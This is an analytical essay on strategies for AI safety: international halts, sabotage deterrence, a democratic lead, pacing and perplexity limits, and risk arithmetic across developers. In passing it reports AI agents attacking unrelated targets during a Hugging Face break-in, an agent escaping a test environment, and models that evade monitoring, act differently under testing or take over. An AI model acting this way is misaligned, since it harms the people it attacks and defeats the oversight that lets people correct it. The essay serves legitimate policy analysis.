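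To enforce this, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in any unmonitored place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Anyone trying to reach the upper threshold much sooner would have to hide many more chips.

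Limits on computation weaken as researchers learn to get the same result from less of it. Ngo had cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result halved about every 15 months. At that rate, after ten years of unrestricted research, a training run just under the limit could match one that would need 256 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a few people can work on an idea without buying anything a government can track.

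Under a halt, nobody has to align a superintelligence, and the AI systems already in use need only be safe at their present abilities. The burden is on governments, which might have to enforce the treaty for decades. If the treaty had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly chance were 5%, that would fall to about 21%.

Partial halts would gain much less time. MIRI's team estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

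Amodei, whose company would have to stop, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that it is undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and people can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to America stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that binds China and lets each side check the other. MIRI's team designed its draft treaty for countries that do not trust each other. They concede that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets, but they think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction is worth these drawbacks. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

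The remaining question is whether people can build powerful AI safely in the time available. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not, so he and MIRI disagree less about what to do with an AI that nobody can align than about whether people are in that position now.

### How a halt would end

If a ban lasts until AI is safe, somebody has to decide when it is safe. MIRI expected regulators to find this very difficult. Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on making people more intelligent or on copying human brains into computers. He argued that this would be much less risky, that a government could more easily tell whether it had succeeded, and that smarter people could then take on alignment.

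A reader of MIRI's announcement objected that brain copying was many decades away, while dangerous AI was only a few years away. Breeding for intelligence might take a century or two. The halt is meant to provide that time, but this makes the plan much more demanding, because the treaty has to last as long as the science takes. Another reader thought people should start building up the field of brain copying at once, in case any halt turned out to be short or fragile.

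Byrnes had objected to a similar proposal by Dai, arguing that cleverer people would speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI. An enforced halt would partly address this objection by making the dangerous research illegal. The objection also implies that enhancing human intelligence without a halt could make matters worse.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy relied on fear of attack, rather than a treaty, to deter any country from building a superintelligence on its own. If a country came close, its rivals would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten their survival, so they would have strong reasons to sabotage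 the project first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on power supplies and finally attack the data centres physically. The three thought the great powers were already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They wanted governments to make the stand-off more stable, for example by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. They also wanted countries to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because it would invite sabotage.

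Under this plan, as under a halt, nobody has to align a superintelligence soon. Each country has to keep its AI below the level that would provoke an attack, and rivals have to be able to see that it does. This changes what good security means, because deterrence would fail if nobody could observe or damage a project. MIRI's 2017 criteria, by contrast, called for strong protection against spies and leaks.

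Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney set out the main criticisms in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). No single event shows that an AI project has become a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Satellites cannot detect a better training method. Sabotage may also gain little time if the target has copies of its models and can replace its chips, which was Dai's objection to melting the GPUs. A country whose data centre has been bombed may also retaliate.

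Bostrom's example of a moderate takeoff allows only nine months between human level and the crossover. If rivals took five months to notice and two to agree on a response, they would have two months left to act. In a fast takeoff they would have no time to act.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence does not need a perfectly clear line, because countries already deter one another from actions whose limits are vague. To be deterred, a government need only think an attack is likely enough. The original strategy treated the automation of AI research as the most dangerous step, which gives rivals something to watch for, but automation also happens by degrees. Anthropic can estimate what share of its research Claude leads, but a rival could not work out from that estimate what percentage should trigger a strike.

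The threat of sabotage is also meant to deter a deliberate bid for dominance, but in a gradual takeoff a company might instead reach dangerous abilities by improving a commercial product every few months, and no single improvement would be worth a war. Deterrence seems most useful as a reason to negotiate, since a country that fears sabotage may prefer to let inspectors in. MIRI's draft treaty would also allow members to disrupt a forbidden project, but under rules they had agreed on beforehand.

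### A lead for the democracies

Other writers wanted one side to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. He expected the United States government to take charge of the work within a few years and wanted AI companies to protect their secrets from China much better in the meantime. In his plan, a close alliance of democracies would build the AI, and other countries could share the benefits if they agreed not to build their own. The alliance would eventually offer China a deal from a position of strength.

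A long lead was also Aschenbrenner's answer to the alignment problem. He thought a lead of two years instead of two months could be decisive, because the leader could spend some of that time on safety. In 2017, MIRI had wanted a lead for the same reason.

Amodei proposed a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calling it an "entente" strategy, a name he took from analysts at RAND. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually its remaining adversaries would be better off giving up the competition.

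Relying on a coalition's lead requires much more of AI than a halt or deterrence does. The coalition's best systems would be the most capable in the world, and they would have to be safe in military use and ready before anyone else's. No AI would have to govern the future, but the coalition's own AI would have to be aligned and give it a decisive advantage.

The plan would keep much of the idea of a singleton, which by Bostrom's definition can be a democratic world republic as well as a machine. If the entente worked as Amodei hoped, the coalition would have no competitors and could block any threat to its supremacy. Whether that made it a singleton would depend mostly on whether it acted as a single agent. Its members might disagree, voters could replace their leaders, and its advantage might not last. A coalition in which one country ran the AI and the others only received its benefits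 would be much closer to the original idea, but it would add the danger of a coup inside that country.

MIRI's treaty would also create a dominant authority, though only over AI. Its council would restrict what everyone else could build, possibly for decades. Both plans therefore need a way to make sure the people in charge give up their power or use it well.

OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* favours a balance of power in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". That would avoid a singleton, but it would leave several powerful projects running without settling what would stop any of them from making a fatal mistake.

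Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that the outcome would be safe if the right side won the race to superintelligence. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the online companion to their book, says that an AI does not take on the preferences of whoever is nearest to it. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its developers intend, their good intentions do not help. The physicist Max Tegmark had made the same objection to the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

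Amodei answers that the risk depends on how people build AI. He has also changed his view of what the coalition should do with its lead. In 2024 he emphasized scaling quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of his two essays on pacing, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

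He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive, manipulate or hack effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Developers can now learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, he said. This is close to Carlsmith's argument that restraint achieves more once AI is capable enough to be useful for safety work.

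The lead may be too short. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could not spend two years on safety without falling behind unless the lead grew or China slowed as well. He wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, which might lengthen the lead, and to seek an agreement with China on safety. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help in an emergency, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

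Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the risk cannot become very small without many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate with China. He thinks the United States should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. He would thus rely on the lead only if a halt fails.

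### Slowing one company down

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 for two reasons. AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

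He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days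 after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Lifland's group estimated how long such measures would delay two milestones. One is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants a law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first. The estimates generously assume that this requirement would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

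| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. By the same modelling, the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when the run begins. A waiting period works better because it keeps the newest AI out of the work of building the next one.

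Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are only months apart. He was describing what Anthropic gave up by delaying, while Lifland was estimating how much the delay postponed the danger, so they can both be right. The delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, and Lifland's figure does not measure whether it did.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Evaluators with the same access as employees could settle such questions without a whistleblower.

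### Whether a careful company should race at all

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. For example, he says, recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and after a few such messages those companies usually become much more interested in that practice.

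Mowshowitz (2026) objects to this strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and leads others to do both. He thinks this is a bad exchange because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, especially since Amodei admits that a company can still influence others from second place.

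A defender of Anthropic in the LessWrong discussion used rough numbers to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. The defender assumed an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic had a one-in-four chance of being first, staying in the race would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 65%.

That gain would disappear if Anthropic's presence made everybody race harder and so lowered all the chances by five points. The argument depends on how much a careful company speeds up the others, which nobody has measured. Under the same argument, Anthropic can ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, without contradicting itself.

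### A ceiling on intelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. They wrote that AI should increase people's power, which was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

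OpenAI's reason for a ceiling goes beyond the risk of misalignment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Yudkowsky's first plan allowed developers to build an AI of any power once they had solved alignment. Under OpenAI's proposal, they would still have to stop at the limit until people's understanding caught up.

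Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a closed test environment. Their proposed shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that exceeded it.

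### Measuring the limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure the week before. Pretraining teaches a model to assign a probability to each possible next token. The "loss" is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the "perplexity" is e to the power of the loss. Lower values of both are better. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

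Pachocki expects models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 to have new transformative abilities, though he does not know what those abilities will be. He also expects these models to be harder to audit and more aware of when people are testing them. He therefore wants developers to agree not to train models below a certain loss until the developers have, for example, a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

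Companies would first have to make their scores comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.5, and the second model looks much more advanced. Scoring both models per word on the same text would remove most of this difference.

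Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

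Kaplan thinks a developer could also cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained as capable, at almost no cost. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with Amodei's waiting period.

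Pachocki had anticipated part of this, since he proposed using perplexity "and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity missed progress outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project also defended him in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, though they agree that companies could game the measure. They imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, whose perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every token containing that letter. Auditors would easily catch this, but they might find it hard to say whether subtler changes counted as cheating.

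They also warn that models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers. A limit would let unused improvements accumulate, so a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole its methods, could catch up very quickly. The three authors would also restrict research on pretraining methods, much as MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research more widely.

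They still support the proposal because even a temporary limit would gain time, and companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed. Their argument is persuasive if a first limit makes a better one easier to negotiate. If companies treat the first limit as enough and shift their effort to what it doesn't cover, Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning becomes more serious.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

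Any limit that companies set together may also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay. The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

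Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start the work.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but a company that does so may fall behind its competitors without making them any safer. The suit itself cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down.

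The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A law would address their complaint and also bind companies that had not joined any agreement. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, but Lotz reports that demand for new restrictions is growing ahead of an expected shift in the balance of power in Washington.

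## Which alignment requirements fell and which rose

A halt or an agreed limit can work without an AI that can stop every other project. If building that AI was the hardest part of the early plans, no longer needing it should have made alignment easier. The table compares five plans on Carlsmith's six components of a success bar. Its last two rows add how many projects have to succeed and for how long, which the components leave out.

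| | Sovereign AI | Pivotal act by a minimal AGI | Automated alignment research | International halt | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | Steer the whole future | Invent one technology that stops all other projects | Match the best human alignment researchers | Nothing beyond today's AI | Anything up to a shared limit that can rise |
| Safety properties | Hold the right goal permanently | Do the task without seizing power | Do honest research and attempt no takeover | Stay safe at present abilities | Stay open to monitoring at each level |
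| Elicitation | One instruction at the start | A few engineering tasks | Its best work, on safety as well as capability | Ordinary uses | Ordinary uses, plus safety research |
| Competitiveness | Finish before any careless rival | Keep a lead long enough for safety work | Keep safety research level with capability research | Very little, while the halt holds | A cost that companies can bear if all of them pay it |
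| Verification | Near-certainty before switching on | A full account of how the system thinks | Checks on the research and on the AI that did it | Checks on chips and laboratories | Comparable measurements, and proof of safeguards before each limit |
| Scaling | Every level of intelligence | Work, or fail safely, if smarter than planned | Carry over to each successor | None until the halt ends | Carry over to the next limit |
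| Projects that must succeed | One | One | Every project that reaches dangerous ability | No AI project, but nearly every government | Every company near the limit |
| For how long | One launch, with permanent effects | One act, then a stable period | Until something ends the acute risk period | Possibly decades | As long as anyone can pass the limit |

### The first system that people have to trust

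The level of capability required has fallen most clearly. A minimal AGI had to invent something that no government could resist, whereas an automated researcher only has to match the best human experts in one field. Under a halt, people would rely only on AI no more capable than what they already have. Agreed limits would allow more capable AI, though OpenAI has not said how capable.

A lower starting point also shortens the jump that worried Yudkowsky, from training an AI at safe levels of ability to relying on it at dangerous ones. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answered that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a jump, because developers can keep training a system as its ability gradually rises. He agreed that they have to get alignment right on the first critical try, when a failure would be irreversible, but thought they could learn a lot beforehand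 from experiments, such as studying AI that learns to look more aligned than it is.

Christiano saw a drawback in this. A company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force it to solve the problem in time. Experiments protect people only if developers run them and act on the results. Every leading developer now has to do this, not just one careful team as in MIRI's plan.

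He also expected AI to help with research in small ways well before it could double the pace of AI research. Anthropic's 2026 figures fit this, since Claude was leading only about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August. But that share had been under 1% six months earlier, so the period when AI is useful but still fairly weak may be short.

### Safe AI that does not help

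A lower standard for alignment is useful only if meeting it reduces the danger. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Nate Soares of MIRI (writing as So8res, 2022) warned that the word "safety" can lead researchers away from the hard problem of building an AGI that can safely end the acute risk period. They may instead take on the far easier problem of building a harmless, useless AI and arguing that it counts as an AGI. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made the same objection in the discussion, writing that "we already know how to build AI systems that don't destroy the world".

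Soares used Yudkowsky's threshold for a safe AGI, which allows up to a 50% chance of more than a billion deaths. He thought the exact figure hardly mattered if the AGI could also end the acute risk period, because a team that gets such an AGI below 50% has probably solved most of alignment and could go much lower. A weak AI that falls below 50% probably does so only because it is weak. He compared meeting the threshold to having a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Engineers can run the circuit 10,000 times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 98% of the time if the errors are independent. The comparison is loose because nobody can rerun an AGI that has killed everyone.

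The objection affects the newer plans in different ways. It hardly applies to a halt, which relies on government enforcement rather than on what any AI can do. Agreed limits gain time, so their value depends on how people use it. An automated researcher meets the objection only if its research leads to something that also protects people from other developers' AI. METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low mainly because its models' abilities were limited, which is the easy kind of safety.

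Bensinger expected that, as chips and methods improved, an individual would eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a personal computer. He asked a critic of pivotal acts how anyone expected to prevent or survive this. The critic replied that governments and companies would keep a large lead over individuals, and could contain an individual's AGI after it appeared by denying it resources and exposing its plans.

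That reply is reasonable, but it changes what the defenders' AI has to do. Although the first system could be modest, its successors would have to stay ahead of whatever an individual can build, and remain aligned as they improve, for as long as individuals keep getting better computers.

### More systems to keep safe

Under MIRI's plan, rivals mattered until the pivotal act stopped them, but under the newer plans they matter for as long as they can build dangerous AI. Because Carlsmith measures competitiveness against actual rivals, a developer's unchanged methods can become inadequate when a cheaper or more reckless competitor appears.

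The number of AI systems that people have to trust may also rise. Carlsmith describes situations in which AI systems could take over if they chose to, so people's safety depends on what those systems want. Early writers mostly worried about one superintelligence that could easily overpower everyone by itself. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid that situation, because the rest of the world may be much better prepared by the time anyone builds such an AI.

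He finds it harder to see how people could avoid depending on a group of superintelligent agents. If only another superintelligent agent can check the power of the first, then the motives of the agents doing the checking matter too. He is unsure whether this condition holds, but if it does, a balance of power among AIs may not protect people. Carlsmith points out in his later essay that humans became the dominant species without coordinating to take over the world and without any single group ruling it. Competing AIs could push people aside in the same way.

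Companies that agree on limits must be able to verify one another's claims, whereas a single project could rely on its own measurements. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. But Faisal notes that the perplexity scores OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

A law could reduce the number of careless developers without relying on trust. Amodei proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. It would apply to every leading American company. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone would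 not give companies the right incentives. No one could collect damages from a company after a catastrophe that killed its customers and destroyed the courts.

### Fifty developer-years

A simple calculation shows how much the extra developers and years could add to the risk. Suppose five developers each work with dangerous AI for ten years, and each of those 50 developer-years carries the same independent chance, p, of a catastrophe that ends everything. The chance of getting through all ten years is then (1 − p)^50.

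People survive about 60% of the time if p is 1%, and about 36% of the time if p is 2%. With these invented numbers, the five developers do better than a single project attempting a decisive act with a 50% chance of success only if each keeps its yearly risk below about 1.4%, since 0.986^50 is close to one half.

The comparison leaves out dangers before and after the act. Rivals keep working while the decisive project builds its AI. If five developers each run a 1% risk of catastrophe per year for five years before the act, the chance of reaching it is about 78%, and the overall chance of success drops from 50% to about 39%. The act could also set off a disaster. One reader of Soares's post imagined a second team that sees GPUs melting and hurriedly launches its own unfinished AGI.

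However, ten years is long enough only if something has ended the danger by then. If nothing has, and each developer's risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving 20 years is about 37%. The five developers therefore also need a way to end the danger, such as a permanent solution to alignment or defences that make a rogue AI harmless.

The average risk across developers doesn't show whether one of them is much riskier than the rest. Suppose four developers each run a 0.5% risk of catastrophe a year and a fifth runs 4%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is about 54%. If the four careful developers eliminated their risk, it would rise to about 66%. If the careless one became as careful as the others, it would rise to about 78%. In this example, the careful developers would reduce the total risk more by sharing a safety method with the careless one, or by persuading a government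 to require it, than by eliminating their own risk.

Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can change the risk, and make it very small with the right choices. The formula can allow for this. If the risk per developer-year starts at 2% and halves every two years, the chance of survival over ten years is about 68%, compared with 36% at a constant 2%. With the falling risk, the chance of survival never drops below about 67%, however long the five developers continue, because the later years add almost no risk.

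Whether the risk rises or falls matters more than where it starts. If AI grows more powerful faster than people learn to handle it, so that a risk of only 0.5% doubles every two years, the chance of surviving ten years is about 20%. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can keep the risk acceptable as AI becomes more powerful.

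### When failures share a cause

The developers use similar training methods, hire from one another and read the same research, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. A hidden flaw in one company's approach probably exists in the others' too. One reader asked Soares whether two "50% safe" AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people. If the 50% mostly reflects doubt about whether the method works at all, both would succeed or both would fail, and that chance would be closer to 50%.

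The same reasoning applies to five developers in one world. Each row below covers the same 50 developer-years, with an average risk of 2% per developer-year.

| Where the 2% average comes from | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every developer-year carries a 2% risk | 36% |
| Even odds that the risk is 0% or 4% throughout | 56% |
| A one-in-five chance that it is 10% throughout, otherwise 0% | 80% |

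The chance of survival rises down the table because the developers' failures become more correlated. In the last row, people are almost certain to die if the methods are bad, but the methods are probably good. If developers' failures mostly share a cause, treating the risks as independent makes a world with many developers look worse than it is.

A shared cause could also make a pivotal act fail. If current methods cannot align ordinary research AI, a project using those methods will almost certainly fail to align an AI that can disarm the world. The choice of plan matters most when only one would work. If the methods can align a human-level research AI but fail on anything much more powerful, many cautious developers do better than one project attempting a pivotal act. If the methods work only for an extremely careful team with plenty of time, the single project does better, provided it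 has the lead.

Developers can also raise one another's risk directly. Suppose all five normally run a 1% risk a year, but a race pushes everyone to 5% for one year. The chance of surviving ten years falls from about 60% to about 49%. A near-disaster could have the opposite effect if it frightened all five into slowing down. This would require responses like Amodei's call for a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face, although one company's delay does little unless others follow.

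### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

The new plans require less of the first system partly because they leave the hardest system for later. Carlsmith's definitions help distinguish solving a problem from putting it off.

In the *Notes*, the alignment problem is solved when people have avoided a bad AI takeover, built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agent, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant portion of those benefits from the agents themselves. The later essay makes the last condition slightly stricter, requiring that people be able to safely elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities. "Access" means that people could have the benefits if they chose, so the condition still holds if they could use AI to cure a disease but decide not to.

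This definition leaves out both standards that Carlsmith set aside. He considers the standard of an AI fit for unlimited power unclear and needlessly ambitious. A superintelligence could do useful work without sharing people's values, as long as its motives and circumstances kept it from taking over. People might not even need to build their extrapolated wishes into it. Carlsmith thinks an AI that answers questions honestly would probably be enough, because people could ask it what they would want on reflection and use its answers to decide which actions to allow other AI systems.

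He considers the strawberry standard too weak because it covers only one narrow capability, which somebody then uses to make the world safer, and he wants to have solved more of the problem. He also wants a much better than 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and superintelligent help afterwards.

Carlsmith describes two other ways to escape catastrophe. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, which is the situation in December 2026. They *handle* it if they build such agents without losing control but can't safely get the agents' main benefits, perhaps because they can use the agents only for mathematics or only in a sealed environment. In either case, people could still get the benefits of superintelligence another way, for instance from many fast AI systems that are only slightly smarter than humans. Carlsmith would accept losing some of the benefits if that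 made a takeover much less likely.

The five plans fall at different points on this scale. A halt avoids the problem, and agreed limits avoid it until they allow superintelligence. Building a minimal AGI would handle the problem if the AGI were superintelligent but safe only for its few assigned tasks, and would avoid it if the AGI fell short of superintelligence. Automated alignment research aims to solve the problem, usually by building a safe human-level researcher first.

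Beyond a solution, the sovereign AI needed what Carlsmith calls "complete alignment" with people's wishes on reflection, and permanent safety at every level of ability. Carlsmith doubts that people should try to settle all this in advance. He notes that people already die without having settled the future, and leave it to others whom they broadly trust to correct their mistakes.

Putting off superintelligence would be a mistake if it left people no better prepared, but Carlsmith argues that they would have better help. If a superintelligence tried its hardest and could not work out how to build a more capable successor safely, he argues, people today would not have done better by thinking ahead. But *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out that a superintelligence could work completely differently from today's AI and need completely different techniques for aligning it and checking the result.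 If so, success with weaker systems would be poor evidence about the stronger one. That success would mainly provide capable research assistants, which would still have to find the new techniques in time.

The same article questions whether alignment is enough, because somebody has to choose the intentions that an AI follows. An AI that faithfully serves a company may put the company's profits ahead of people the company has no reason to care about. This danger would exist with a single developer too, but with many competing developers it is harder to fix by putting a better person in charge, because anyone who puts profit second may lose out to competitors.

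Carlsmith's definition also leaves out the table's two extra rows, since it doesn't require a developer who has solved alignment to end the acute risk period, or even to be able to. He wanted to focus on the technical problem, and some ways of stabilizing the world, such as heavy top-down control, frighten him. MIRI's minimal AGI, by contrast, had to get the world out of danger for its developers to succeed, but they didn't have to learn to use a superintelligence for anything else.

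### How much came from dropping the act

Required capability fell only partly because people gave up on a single decisive act. MIRI is the clearest case of a group that gave up on one, and its standard for superintelligence did not fall. In October 2022, Bensinger listed three ways to stop AGI from spreading: existing technology (for example, a worldwide ban on GPUs outside one shared project), early AGI, or another advanced technology, such as copies of human brains. He thought the ban seemed impossible and the other two ways were promising.

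By 2024 MIRI was working for a halt, which is close to the option Bensinger had dismissed. It no longer relied on anyone aligning a minimal AGI in the near future, so its short-term plan required no aligned AI more capable than existing systems. MIRI still thought that nobody should build a superintelligence before understanding it far better, but it had changed its view of who would stop the other projects.

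Christiano, by contrast, never held the pivotal-act plan, so he could not have lowered his standard by giving it up. He was working out methods for competitive AI that leaves people in control while MIRI was still recommending a task AGI, and in 2022 he called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". Drexler's drafts date from 2016, before MIRI published its chain of eight steps, and OpenAI adopted automated alignment research in August 2022, before MIRI turned to policy. The plans that need less from their first trusted system were therefore available before the main supporters of the pivotal act abandoned it.

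Progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, probably mattered more. It made gradual training the normal way to build AI, and it produced systems that were useful for research while people could still control them. Christiano wrote in 2022 that five years of progress in language models had given significant evidence that developers could build competitive AI by training it to imitate human thought, and he put the chance of this at around 50–50. An AI that learned to think partly by imitating people looked easier to supervise than the alien planner Yudkowsky expected.

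Deep learning also made MIRI's version of the act harder to carry out. MIRI wanted developers to explain all the computation behind their system's general intelligence, and nobody can do that for a large neural network. MIRI cited the failure of its research programme and the arrival of GPT-4 as reasons for changing strategy. It therefore dropped the act partly because of the same progress that made the newer plans possible.

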